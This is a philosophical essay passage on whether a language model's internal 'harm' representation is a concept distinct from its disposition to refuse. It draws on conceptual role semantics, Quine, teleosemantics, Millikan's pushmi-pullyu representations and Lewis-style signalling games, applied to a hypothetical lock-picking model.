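If only some links define the concept, something must determine which ones. Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) contains the most detailed proposal. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, gives its general form, in which a concept F is the unique concept C that a thinker possesses only by meeting a certain condition. For the concept expressed by "and", the thinker must find three inferences primitively compelling because of their form: from *p* and *q* to "*p* and *q*", from "*p* and *q*" to *p*, and from "*p* and *q*" to *q*.

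An inference is primitively compelling for a thinker if it meets three requirements:

- The thinker finds it compelling.
- The thinker does not find it compelling because of an inference from other premises or principles.
- To possess the concept, the thinker need not treat the correctness of the inference as answerable to anything else.

The inference from "this is harmful" to "someone is likely to be worse off" looks like a good candidate for part of what defines the concept of harm. If a model labeled a tutorial harmful without predicting that anyone was likely to be worse off, we would wonder what the label meant. The inference from "this is harmful" to "decline" looks like a much weaker candidate, because it relies on further premises. The lock-picking model draws it only if the harm exceeds a threshold that depends on the expected benefit and the system prompt.

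Peacocke's theory also provides a check on this result. It requires a concept to refer to whatever would make the inferences in its possession condition correct. "And", for example, must stand for the function that makes its three inferences preserve truth. If "harmful, so decline" were part of the condition for harm, the concept could apply only to things that a model ought to decline. A business plan for a tobacco company would then not be harmful, since OpenAI wants its models to write one. This gives the concept the wrong extension, so the inference does not belong in the condition. The check is not quite decisive, because Ludwig thinks Peacocke should require the inferences to be rational rather than always correct, and "harmful, so decline" might be a rational default.

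Some philosophers would give action a larger role in defining concepts. Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, proposes that a moral term gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning. If "harmful" works like a moral term, a link to action may be part of its definition. But a plausible link would be weaker than "so decline", perhaps "so there is some reason not to help". That link still holds in Story A, where a higher harm score brings the model closer to refusing. It would fail only if a higher score no longer moved the model toward refusing at all.

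Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, a review of Peacocke's book, doubts that anyone can pick out the links that define a concept. Someone with the concept *dog* can also acquire the concept *dog bath* and tell a dog bath from a bird bath, but these abilities don't define *dog*. Peacocke's best test for telling concepts apart is whether a thought could be news to someone. A person who grasps the concept *dog* already knows that dogs are animals, but it may be news to them that barkers are animals, so *dog* and *barker* are different concepts. Fodor objects that the test gives wrong answers. His character Jones blew himself up because he didn't know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. This would have been news to him, although the two words express one concept.

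Fodor suspects that having a concept never requires accepting a particular informative inference. Even the inference from "dog" to "animal" would fail if dogs turned out to be Martian robots. The inference from "harmful" to "someone is likely to be worse off" may have exceptions too. If a man drinks poison an hour before a bus would have killed him, the poison harms him, but he is arguably no worse off than he would have been without it. In a later book, *Truly Understood*, Peacocke gives truth and reference a larger part in explaining what it is to grasp a concept, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

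### Quine's doubt, and its use against role theories

A less demanding option defines a concept by a small core of inferences that people with very different beliefs can share. For "bachelor", the core might be "man who has never married". For "harmful", it might be that someone's interests suffer, with nothing about refusing included. This option, like Peacocke's, seems to need a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. "Bachelors are unmarried" would be analytic and "bachelors dislike commitment" synthetic.

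Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argues that nobody has explained the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. Defining a sentence as analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, as "all bachelors are unmarried men" becomes "all unmarried men are unmarried men", leaves synonymy unexplained. Two expressions can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do. Synonyms could also be required to remain interchangeable in sentences that begin with "necessarily", but Quine thinks we understand "necessarily", in the sense this requires, only if we already understand "analytic". He therefore considers the explanation close to circular.

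The heart and kidney example fits the lock-picking model before its extra training. The model used one cut-off for both "harmful" and "to be refused", so they picked out the same requests, but this doesn't show that they were the same concept.

A developer might try to settle the matter by writing a definition into the model's instructions, such as "harmful means likely to leave someone worse off". Quine considers a similar approach for artificial languages, whose inventors can list the rules of meaning. He replies that the list shows which sentences its author has chosen, but not what it is for a sentence to be true by meaning. In a later version of the paper, he compares asking which truths are basic to asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since the answer depends on where someone is going.

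In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore use Quine's doubt about the analytic–synthetic distinction to argue against role theories. They begin with compositionality, the principle that a phrase's meaning depends only on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. Without it, they think, we could not explain how people understand endless new sentences. But whole inferential roles are not compositional. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or from "cow". So if meanings are compositional, they can't be whole inferential roles. A role theorist can reply that only analytic inferences, such as "brown cow, so brown animal", determine meaning, but this reply needs the analytic–synthetic distinction, which Quine says nobody has drawn. It can't all be true that meaning is inferential role, that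 meaning is compositional, and that there is no analytic–synthetic distinction.

Compositionality provides a limited way to distinguish defining links from others. It guarantees the inference from "brown cow" to "brown", because the conclusion is part of the premise. It doesn't distinguish the inference from "cow" to "animal" from the inference from "cow" to "dangerous", because both depend on the single word "cow". The two links about harm likewise depend on the single word "harmful", so compositionality gives no reason to call one of them defining and the other not.

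This argument is a stronger objection to a theory of what the word "harmful" means to a model than to a theory of the state that causes its flags and refusals. A model may give low harm scores to a question about cleaning with bleach and a question about cleaning with ammonia, but a high score to a request to mix them, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. The score for the whole doesn't follow from the scores for the parts. This would be a serious defect in a theory of word meaning, but a good estimate of harm should work this way.

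The lack of a principled line doesn't force anyone into holism either. Block notes that no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet we don't conclude that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore themselves call the usual argument for holism a slippery slope. A developer can choose which links to count based on a purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a model can still screen a school's website has good reason to include "someone is likely to be worse off" and leave out "decline". With that choice, the concept is the same in Story A, and its boundary has moved in Story B. Quine would add that the choice reflects the developer's purpose and that nothing in the network requires it. Those who deny that there is any fact of the matter build on this kind of point.

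### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when it is useful to treat an internal state of a language model as a belief. They propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, rather than a set of defining inferences. The requirements are for representations of truth, but we can adapt them to harm.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state is mostly true where the model ought to know the answer. For harm, the decoded scores should be high for nerve agents and low for bread recipes. Borderline requests would reveal a small shift in the boundary, but they can't be used to test accuracy because they have no agreed answer. Accuracy on easy cases can also mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed statements such as "Paris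 is the capital of France". After they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe for harm could likewise be tracking what is disallowed, or what the model refuses, if the harmful requests in its test are also disallowed and refused.

The second requirement is coherence. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and the decoding method should still work on sentences joined by "and" or negated with "not". A harm state should give the same score to two wordings of the same lock-picking request. The words "Tell me how to" made OpenAI's o3 refuse. Its harm state failed this requirement if those words also changed the harm score, but may have been coherent if they changed only the refusal.

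Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction for truth differs even between positive and negative statements about cities, so models may not meet this requirement well. If burglary, poison and fraud each needed a separate probe, a model might have several harm concepts, and training could move the boundary of one without affecting the others. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity among their requirements largely because it makes a state useful to researchers, and they expect that better methods could find it where simple probes don't.

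Finally, the model has to use the state in a way that suits a belief when it produces its output. In one of their imagined tests, a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. Researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein's discussion suggests that a harm state can meet the last requirement without contributing to refusals. True beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and a model that aims to deceive, although the two behave differently. Similarly, a website filter that never refuses anything could meet the requirement by using a harm score to decide what to flag.

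But accepting any effect at all would be too lenient, since a state that only made the model's sentences slightly longer would qualify without serving as a judgement of harm. A reasonable middle position is to require the state to guide several tasks in which harm matters, in ways that fit the goal of each. If researchers lowered the score for lock-picking, the filter should stop flagging lock-picking tutorials, the warnings should disappear, and an estimate of the likely damage should fall. In Story A the harm state passes this test. It also passes the stricter one, since it still produces refusals at scores above 6.

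These requirements help to establish that a model has a harm concept, but they are little help in determining whether training has moved the concept's boundary. The original lock-picking model and the model in Story B can both meet all four. Both give a burglary plan a high score and a question about how locks work a low one, and both use their scores consistently. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training changes a model's weights, so nothing in their account counts against a model whose scores have all fallen by 2.

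### When a change of prompt changes the answer

A role needs some stability even within one version of a model. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a language model does, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that such models have beliefs and desires. It is doubtful that a state plays the role of a belief if it guides behaviour under one prompt but not under another. If a model refuses to explain lock-picking to a user who writes formally but explains it to one who writes casually, it may seem to have no settled view about lock-picking that training could change.

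Goldstein and Levinstein suggest one reply, which is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, an instance that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another instance writes poems. This lets us keep attributing beliefs, but it complicates the question about training. The boundary between harmful and harmless would vary between sessions, so a fall in refusals might mean that sessions in which fewer requests count as harmful had become more common.

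Their other reply is that the instability is only on the surface. A model might have a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and constant beliefs, but give different answers to different people. In the lock-picking model, *h* would stay at 5 while the style of the request changed *b* or *s*. Millière and Buckner draw a related distinction between competence and performance. A model can fail a task because something unrelated interferes with an ability it has, and it can succeed by a shortcut without having the ability, so its answers are only defeasible evidence of what it can do.

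Millière argued in 2025 that current alignment methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than real deliberation about norms. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a reason for caution about the goals of AI agents, whose behaviour reflects pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and user instructions without a clear order of priority. If Millière's argument applies to refusals, a model may have many separate habits of refusing, each tied to certain words or topics, rather than a general link between the harm state and declining. Further training could then remove some of these habits without affecting the harm state.

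Researchers can test these possibilities by measuring the harm state under both styles of request. If the score stayed at 5 while the refusals varied, that would support the view that the model has a stable harm concept and an unstable disposition to refuse. If the score moved between 3 and 5 with the user's tone, the model would have had no fixed boundary before the extra training, and neither Story A nor Story B would describe it correctly.

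## The view that the concept is an internal representation

Representationalists identify the harm concept with a state inside the network that stands for harmfulness. In the lock-picking model, this state is the pattern of activations that carries the harm score. Representationalists therefore distinguish Story B, where the scores fall, from Story C, where only the cut-offs rise.

But a pattern of activations is a list of numbers, so something has to make it stand for harm rather than, say, rudeness or the topic of chemistry. A theory of content explains what a state stands for, and so also determines the concept's extension. On most such theories, what a concept applies to can differ from what a model applies it to. If the state stands for harm and lock-picking instructions really are harmful, a model that gives them a low score has made a mistake, and its concept still covers them. Story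 B might therefore be a change in the concept's extension or a new error in applying the old concept.

### When harmless chemistry sets off the state

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, a state becomes active for all 100 harmful requests, for all 50 harmless questions about chemistry, and for none of the other 850. The state may stand for harm and misrepresent the 50 harmless questions, or it may stand for "harmful or chemistry-like" and be correct every time. Fodor called the problem of ruling out the second kind of reading the disjunction problem. In his example, someone who sees a cow on a dark night thinks "horse", and a theory of content has to explain why that is a false thought about horses rather than a true thought about things that are either horses or cows on dark nights.

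The problem is hardest for informational theories, which explain content through correlations between inner states and the world. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes this as the most popular approach and cites Fred Dretske and Fodor. In its simplest version, a state represents whatever its activity makes certain. When the state in our sample is active, the chance that the request is harmful is 100/150, but the chance that it is harmful or chemistry-like is 1. On the simple version, the state therefore represents "harmful or chemistry-like". The same problem arises for any state, because we can always widen the description to cover everything that activates it, and then no state could ever be wrong.

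In 1981 Dretske tried to explain how an internal state can be in error by separating a learning period from what comes after. The correlations that hold while a creature is learning determine what the state stands for, and later exceptions count as mistakes. For a network, the obvious learning period is training. If the training data contained no harmless chemistry questions, the state correlated perfectly with harm at the time, so it counts as a mistake when a student's homework question activates it later. But the same question would also have activated the state during training if it had come up. Its absence from the data looks like an accident, and it is odd for the state's meaning to depend on that.

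Fodor's own solution compares how the two links depend on each other. Cows on dark nights make people think "horse" only because horses do, but horses would still make people think "horse" even if cows never did. If harmless chemistry questions likewise set off the state only because harmful requests do, and not the other way round, the state stands for harm. Developers could test half of this by training the model to stop reacting to harmless chemistry. If requests involving burglary and fraud still set off the state, its link to harm doesn't depend on its link to harmless chemistry. The other half is harder to test, because training the model to stop reacting to harmful requests would probably change much else about it.

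### Functions that come from selection

Teleological theories of content, also called teleosemantics, explain error as a kind of malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their supporters usually take an item's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, and a state that activates at the wrong time can still have the function of indicating harm.

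An internal state can represent something even if it is usually active when that thing is absent. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, points out that people blink whenever something comes too close to the eye, and that most of these blinks keep nothing out. The reflex exists because of the few that do. By the same reasoning, a harm state could become active for ten harmless requests for every harmful one and still represent harm, as long as the harmful ones explain why training preserved it.

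The theory also distinguishes what triggers a state from what the state represents. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* describes red-backed salamanders, which forage less when the water carries an odour that snakes usually produce. The odour triggers an internal state, but foraging less helped the salamanders' ancestors only when a predator was nearby. The state therefore represents a predator, and it is in error when the odour is present without a snake. Similarly, chemical vocabulary could trigger a state that represents harm, and that state would be in error when the vocabulary appears where there is no harm.

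Even so, the disjunction problem returns in another form. A frog shoots its tongue at small dark flying things, most of which are flies, and flies are food. Each description fits the cases in which the behaviour fed the frog. In Goldstein and Levinstein's version, which concerns toads, the state represents small, dark, moving objects. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a frog's state represents flies. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) emphasises that frogs kept the habit because the black things tended to be flies, or something nutritious.

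Part of this disagreement is about where in the system to look for the function. Artiga distinguishes theories based only on the mechanism that produces a state from theories, like Millikan's, based on the mechanism that uses it. On a producer-based theory, the state represents what the producing mechanism is supposed to detect, which for the toad could easily be small dark movement. On Millikan's theory, it represents the condition that had to hold for the mechanism using it to succeed, and swallowing a small dark thing helps a toad only if it is food. For a harm state, the mechanism that uses it is whatever part of the network determines the response, and what counts as success depends on training.

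### One state, two rounds of training

A state that first formed in pretraining survived because it helped the network predict text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out an argument that the state is correct only if it helps with that prediction. If so, a high harm score for lock-picking instructions is correct when it helps predict what people write about lock-picking, whether or not the instructions ever hurt anyone. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, similarly holds that embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode words, describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. A harm state with such content would stand for something like "the kind of thing people call harmful".

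Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic. They treat training as a form of artificial selection, and cite evidence that networks that learned to continue a board game came to represent the state of the board, which helps to predict the next moves. Representing who gets hurt may similarly help a network predict the text of a court report, so pretraining could select for an internal state that tracks harm itself.

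Post-training gives the state a second history that may bear on what it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that models have the causal and historical relations to the world that their states need in order to be about it, particularly if developers have fine-tuned them on human feedback. But feedback can connect a state to the wrong thing. Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests labelled "refuse" are harmful and the other 5 ask for song lyrics. A state that is active for the 95 helps the model earn reward on requests that are both harmful and labelled "refuse". The label explains the reward more directly, because refusing a harmful request labelled "help" would have earned nothing. But harmfulness can also explain it, since people chose those 95 labels because the requests were harmful. Deciding whether the state represents "to be refused"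 or "harmful" is then much like deciding whether a frog's visual state represents small dark things or food.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes to ignore history altogether when assigning functions. On its account, a system has whatever function people design, deploy or use it for, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that stop cracks, and the paper holds that forming plates was the minerals' function although no Roman could have described it. If a school uses a model to keep harmful pages off its website, an internal state that helps by tracking harm has the function of tracking harm. That state misrepresents a chemistry lesson as harmful when it causes the model to block it.

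This theory suits researchers who want to explain why a model fails at its current task. It also has the odd consequence that the function of the state may change without any training, if the school starts using the same model, with the same weights, to block anything off-topic. The theories therefore have different implications for Story B, in which the score for lock-picking falls from 5 to 3.

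| What determines the content | Why a harmless chemistry question is an error | What happens to the extension in Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Present correlations | It isn't one | It shrinks, because lock-picking no longer produces a high score |
| Selection in pretraining for tracking what people call harmful | People would not call the question harmful | It stays the same, and the model is now wrong about lock-picking if people still call it harmful |
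| Selection by refuse-or-help labels | The label was "help" | It shrinks, if the new rewards gave the state a new function |
| Present use | The users want an answer | It stays the same unless the purpose has changed |

The theory based on labels poses the most trouble for anyone who hopes to find a harm concept in a trained model. If the state persists only because refusing is rewarded, it is hard to say why it represents harm and not just "refuse this". It may even be an instruction to decline the request rather than a description of it.

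### Describing and directing

Millikan distinguishes descriptive representations, which are supposed to match the world, from directive ones, which the world is supposed to match. She uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list and an inventory of the shopper's bag, which can contain the same words. If the bag doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the inventory, the inventory is wrong. Similarly, a list of requests could record which ones are harmful or specify which ones to block.

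In Millikan's theory, a representation is directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents. A representation is descriptive if its users can succeed in the normal way only when some condition holds, and that condition is what it describes. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is descriptive. It can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan returned the umbrella, but it serves either purpose properly only if the umbrella is there.

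Some representations both describe and direct. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call directs the chicks to come and eat, because its function is to bring them, and it describes food as being there, because it only benefits them if there is food. Millikan calls such representations pushmi-pullyu, after the Doctor Dolittle animal that faces both ways. Each is a single representation rather than a description joined to a command. The call leads straight to the running, without the chick first combining a belief that there is food with a desire to eat. For this reason Millikan thinks pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than pure beliefs and pure desires, which are useless until a creature can combine them. She also finds them in human language, as when a parent says "we don't eat peas with our fingers", and suggests that words like "rude"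 are at least close relatives.

A harm state that led directly to refusal would be like the hen's call, with content something like "harmful request here; decline". In the lock-picking model, the harm state combines with an expected benefit and a system prompt before the model responds, so it is more like the belief about the umbrella.

### Whether every representation is also a command

Artiga argues that Millikan can't draw this line, because her theory implies that every representation faces both ways:

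1. A state is a representation only if it stands between a producer and a user that have the right functions.
2. The user can perform its function in the normal way only if some condition holds, so the state describes that condition.
3. The producer's function is to help the user, so the state is supposed to make the user have certain effects.
4. A state that is supposed to make its user have an effect directs the user to have that effect.

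It follows that every representation both describes and directs, simply because it is a representation. Artiga notes that Millikan and her followers want to deny this because they hope to explain how pure beliefs and pure desires developed from pushmi-pullyu representations, which do both.

The obvious reply is that a state commands something only if it leads to one particular response. Papineau holds that a state no longer devoted to any specific behaviour becomes purely informational. Artiga answers with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. Even if some beavers responded to the splash by hiding and others by running, guarding the burrow or stopping to think, the splash would still stand for danger, because danger is the condition that makes all these responses worthwhile. But to work that out, we need to know which responses the splash is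 supposed to produce, so there must be a definite set of them.

The argument seems right that a definite set of responses is needed, but it is less clear that the set amounts to a command. A splash that was supposed to produce whichever of four responses suited the beaver would guide it no more than the information that danger was near. Artiga allows that states with many uses may have much less definite directive content than states with one, and this difference of degree may be enough to distinguish the harm concept from a disposition to refuse.

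One can also accept the argument but blame Millikan's theory of content rather than the idea of pushmi-pullyu representations. Whatever the right theory of content is, something has to explain how simple organisms fit their behaviour to their surroundings without drawing inferences. A defender of the idea may want to restrict it to simple organisms, because a creature that can detach the descriptive half and reason from it has an ordinary description. For a model, this means checking whether it can use "this is harmful" as a premise when declining is not an option, for example to estimate the damage a burglary would do.

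### A signal with one user

David Lewis's signalling game, from 1969, makes the question precise. *Communication and Representation* (2020) treats the game as a minimal model of communication and extends it to signalling inside organisms. We can therefore take the part of a network that reads a request as the sender, and the part that decides what to do as the receiver. The request is harmful or harmless, with equal probability. The sender sees which it is and sends one of two signals, m₁ or m₂, which have no meaning at the start. The receiver sees only the signal and rejects or accepts the request. Both get 1 if the receiver rejects a harmful request or accepts a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

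Each player has four possible strategies. The table gives the average payoff for each combination.

| | Reject on m₁, accept on m₂ | Accept on m₁, reject on m₂ | Always reject | Always accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m₁ if harmful, m₂ if harmless** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **m₂ if harmful, m₁ if harmless** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always m₁** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always m₂** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis called the two combinations that score 1 "signalling systems". Players can learn one without agreeing on it in advance. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a simple way to do this. The sender has an urn for each kind of request, and the receiver has an urn for each signal. The players draw balls to choose what to do, and whenever they succeed, they add another ball of the kind they drew. This makes successful choices more likely, and the signals can gradually acquire a use.

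Suppose the players settle on the first signalling system. The sender sends m₁ only when the request is harmful, so m₁ could be a report, "this is harmful". The receiver always responds to m₁ by rejecting the request, so it could equally be an order, "reject this". Someone who knew every move the players had made would have no reason to prefer one translation to the other. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, says that such signals refer to a pair consisting of a state of the world and an act. Likewise, a harm state that only ever produces refusals could equally be read as a report that the request is harmful or an order to refuse it.

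### A signal with two users

The game can also have a second receiver that collects test attacks, which are harmful requests developers use to check whether other models refuse them. This receiver should accept harmful requests and reject harmless ones, the opposite of what the chat receiver should do. The players then get 1 only if both receivers act correctly.

The sender and receivers can succeed in two ways. In the first, the sender uses a shared signal, sending m₁ to both receivers when the request is harmful and m₂ to both when it is harmless. The chat receiver then rejects on m₁ and accepts on m₂, while the collector does the opposite. In the second, the sender decides what each receiver should do and sends them separate signals. When the request is harmful, the sender sends m₁ to the chat receiver and m₂ to the collector, and when the request is harmless, it does the reverse. Both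 receivers reject on m₁ and accept on m₂.

If we pick a case of m₁ at random, without knowing which receiver it went to, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Chance that the request is harmful | Chance that the receiver rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 | 1 |
| Two receivers, shared signal | 1 | ½ |
| Two receivers, separate signals | ½ | 1 |

The shared signal reveals exactly what the request is but nothing about the act, as we would expect of a report. The reverse is true of a separate signal, which is like an order. This game is a version of one Kevin Zollman published in 2011.

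The second receiver helps us choose between the two translations only because its job differs from the first one's. If it were another chat assistant, it would also reject on m₁, so every case of m₁ would still involve both a harmful request and a rejection, and the two translations would fit equally well. We also need to observe both receivers. With the chat receiver alone, we would see m₁ whenever a request was harmful and a rejection whenever m₁ arrived, whether the sender was using shared signals or separate ones. Similarly, a researcher who studies a harm state only while a model answers users can't tell whether it is a report or an order, however precise the measurements are.

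The shared signal can be read as the report "this is harmful", which would stay the same if developers added more receivers. It could also be read as a two-part order for the chat receiver to reject and the collector to accept, but that order would need a new clause for each added receiver. For example, a third receiver that estimated damage would require a third clause, even though nothing about the sender had changed.

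### Rival criteria

The table illustrates Zollman's criterion. A signal is a report if it carries perfect information about the state of the world but not about the act, and an order if the reverse holds. Huttegger had earlier proposed a different test, based on a suggestion by Lewis. Under that test, a signal is a report if the receiver has to deliberate and the sender must not, and an order if those roles are swapped. By deliberation Huttegger means any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output such as a decision, so it doesn't require conscious thought.

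*Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* applies the test to vervet monkeys. When they hear a leopard alarm, they usually run up a tree at once, so the call is like an order. When they hear a snake alarm, they stand on two legs and look around before deciding what to do, so that call is more like a report. In the lock-picking model, the score is a report by Huttegger's criterion, because the part that decides whether to refuse weighs it against other considerations. In a model that refused as soon as the score rose, without weighing anything else, the score would be closer to an order.

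Zollman objected that each signal in Huttegger's game still carries perfect information about both the state and the act. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) objects to earlier approaches in general, and argues that models should adopt the criteria linguists use to classify types of clause, which don't depend on who deliberated.

Chen's criticism covers both criteria. A report and an order can concern the same thing, as "the door is closed" and "close the door" do, and many languages mark the difference. Neither Huttegger's game nor Zollman's allows for this. Their signals have no parts, so no part can mark the difference, and in Zollman's game a successful population uses only reports or only orders.

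Chen's alternative gives each signal two parts. One part, m, tracks whether the request is harmful. The other, n, tracks whether the receiver needs to know anything else. Suppose one receiver now does both jobs, chatting on some days and collecting attacks on others, and can see which job it has. On some days a special rule requires it to reject harmful requests and accept harmless ones whatever its job. The sender then adds n₁, and the receiver can act on the signal alone, so Chen counts the signal as an order. On other days the sender adds n₂, and the receiver must also take its job into account, so the signal is a report. The part that means "harmful" is the same in both cases. In simulations of simple learning, about a third of the runs that reached perfect coordination produced signals with separable parts like these. In the rest, at least one part had no fixed meaning of its own.

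Chen concedes that one could read every signal in this game as a report, with n₁ reporting that the special rule applies. A network's activations don't need a grammatical marker, so the complaint that earlier games lack one matters less for a harm state than for a language. The idea of shared content matters more, because if an order can contain the same harm component as a report, finding information about harm in a state doesn't prove that the state is only a report. We still have to see how the rest of the network uses that state.

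### Commands and mere triggers

A state that makes a model refuse might trigger the refusal without commanding it. The heart makes blood carry oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to say that it orders the blood to do so. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such things triggers and argues that a directive representation must be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can produce a grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions, depending on the object. It makes sense to say that this state represents grasping, because that explains how the monkey succeeds when conditions vary. A motor neuron makes a muscle contract in only one way, so an ordinary causal explanation is enough.

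Ward adds that the state's contribution must be specific, meaning that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Brain states that maintain balance help people throw, but they don't represent throwing. She requires only that the state could work through different behaviours, even if it always works through the same one.

By this standard, a state that only produces the sentence "I can't help with that" is a trigger. To find out whether a model has anything more, researchers could prevent it from using its stock refusals. If the state then led the model to give a vague answer, change the subject or leave out the dangerous step, the state would be producing the same outcome in several ways, since in each case the user doesn't get the dangerous information. Ward's account would count the state as a representation of that outcome.

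The account depends on how finely we divide behaviours. "I can't help with that" and "I'm unable to assist" could count as two behaviours, just as a heart beating 80 times a minute could count as doing something different from one beating 90 times. Ward offers two possible replies without fully endorsing either. The purpose of an explanation may determine which differences matter, or two behaviours may count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. The first reply seems good enough here, since someone worried about dangerous information has no reason to care how a refusal is worded.

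Ward argues that her requirement does not conflict with the signalling games, in which a tighter link to behaviour makes a signal more like an order. In her view, those theories classify signals already assumed to be representations, whereas she asks what makes a state a representation in the first place. The two ideas are also compatible if we separate behaviours from outcomes. A command is tied to an outcome even when it leaves the behaviour open, whereas a report leaves the outcome open too, because what follows from it depends on the user's goal.

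### The test of several unlike decisions

If one internal state informs several decisions in which harm calls for different outcomes, we should describe it as a representation of harm and not as a command to refuse. Refusing a request, flagging a web page and warning a reader are not different enough, because all three help keep harmful material from doing damage, and a single command to prevent damage could produce them. Collecting test attacks is a better case, because there the model should seek out what it would otherwise withhold.

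Suppose researchers find a state they suspect represents harm, and they artificially strengthen it while a model processes a harmless question about yoga. The two descriptions lead to different predictions.

| The model's task | If the state stands for harm | If the state is a command to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | It refuses | It refuses |
| Collect harmful requests as test attacks | It adds the question to the collection | It leaves the question out or declines the task |
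| Estimate how much damage an answer could do | Its estimate rises | It declines, or its estimate stays the same |

Researchers can make comparisons of this kind by steering models along separate directions for harm and for refusal. The results are informative only if the researchers alter the same state in each task. A model could have one state for refusing and another for collecting attacks, and the two could happen to become active together. This case would be like the game with separate signals.

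The test also helps with the label problem. If a state is used only for refusing, the label "refuse" explains its success as well as harm does. If the state is also used to pick out useful test attacks and predict damage, the label explains much less, because a request for song lyrics carries the label but is a poor test attack and injures nobody. As with the beavers, the state most plausibly stands for the condition that makes all its uses succeed. For the same reason, researchers should include cases where policy disallows something harmless or allows something harmful. A state that ranked song lyrics above a tobacco company's business plan in every task would inform several decisions, but it would more plausibly stand for "disallowed" than for "harmful".

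The test is less useful for locating the boundary. In Story B, the lower scores still inform every decision, so the state passes the test both before and after training. The test can, however, reveal a change that doesn't affect the scores. Suppose further training cut every connection from the harm state except the one to refusal. The same requests would activate the state as strongly as before, and a probe would read it just as well, but the model would no longer use it to flag pages, estimate damage or recognise an attack. A developer who checked only which requests activated the state would conclude that the model's concept of harm had not changed.

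## The view that there is no fact of the matter

A developer might never find out whether Story A or Story B is true of a retrained model, because the tests are too few or the measurements too crude. One story could still be true and the other false. Some philosophical arguments support a stronger claim, that neither story is true to the exclusion of the other. If so, even a complete record of the network would not favour either story.

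The best case for the stronger claim starts from the modest premise that what a model believes, wants and means depends entirely on physical facts, including facts about its weights, activations, training and surroundings. If two descriptions fit all of those facts equally well, nothing else could make one true and the other false. The rest of the case consists of arguments that rival descriptions of a mind can fit all the facts.

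When asked, the model still calls lock-picking instructions harmful in Story A but not in Story B. To conclude from this difference that the stories don't fit the same facts, we would have to know what the model means by "harmful".

### Belief, desire and meaning

Donald Davidson held that a choice generally depends on how much the agent values the possible outcomes and how likely it thinks they are. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to lock-picking instructions leading to a burglary, and gives the harm of a burglary a weight of 50 and the benefit of helping a weight of 4. The expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which exceeds 4, so the model refuses. After further training, it helps. The training may have lowered the probability to 0.06, or it may have lowered the weight of a burglary to 30. Either change reduces the expected harm to 3, which is less than the benefit.

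We could ask the model how likely a burglary is, but we would have to interpret its answer. This seems circular, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, because we need to know what speakers believe to work out what their sentences mean, and what their sentences mean to work out what they believe. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is rational and has beliefs much like the interpreter's own, which is known as the principle of charity. The interpreter can then work out meanings from the circumstances in which the speaker accepts each sentence.

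Charity still leaves some choices open. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, someone regularly calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and has true beliefs about emeralds, or that she means blue and has false ones. Davidson thought nothing in the world decides between these interpretations, as long as we stick to the one we choose.

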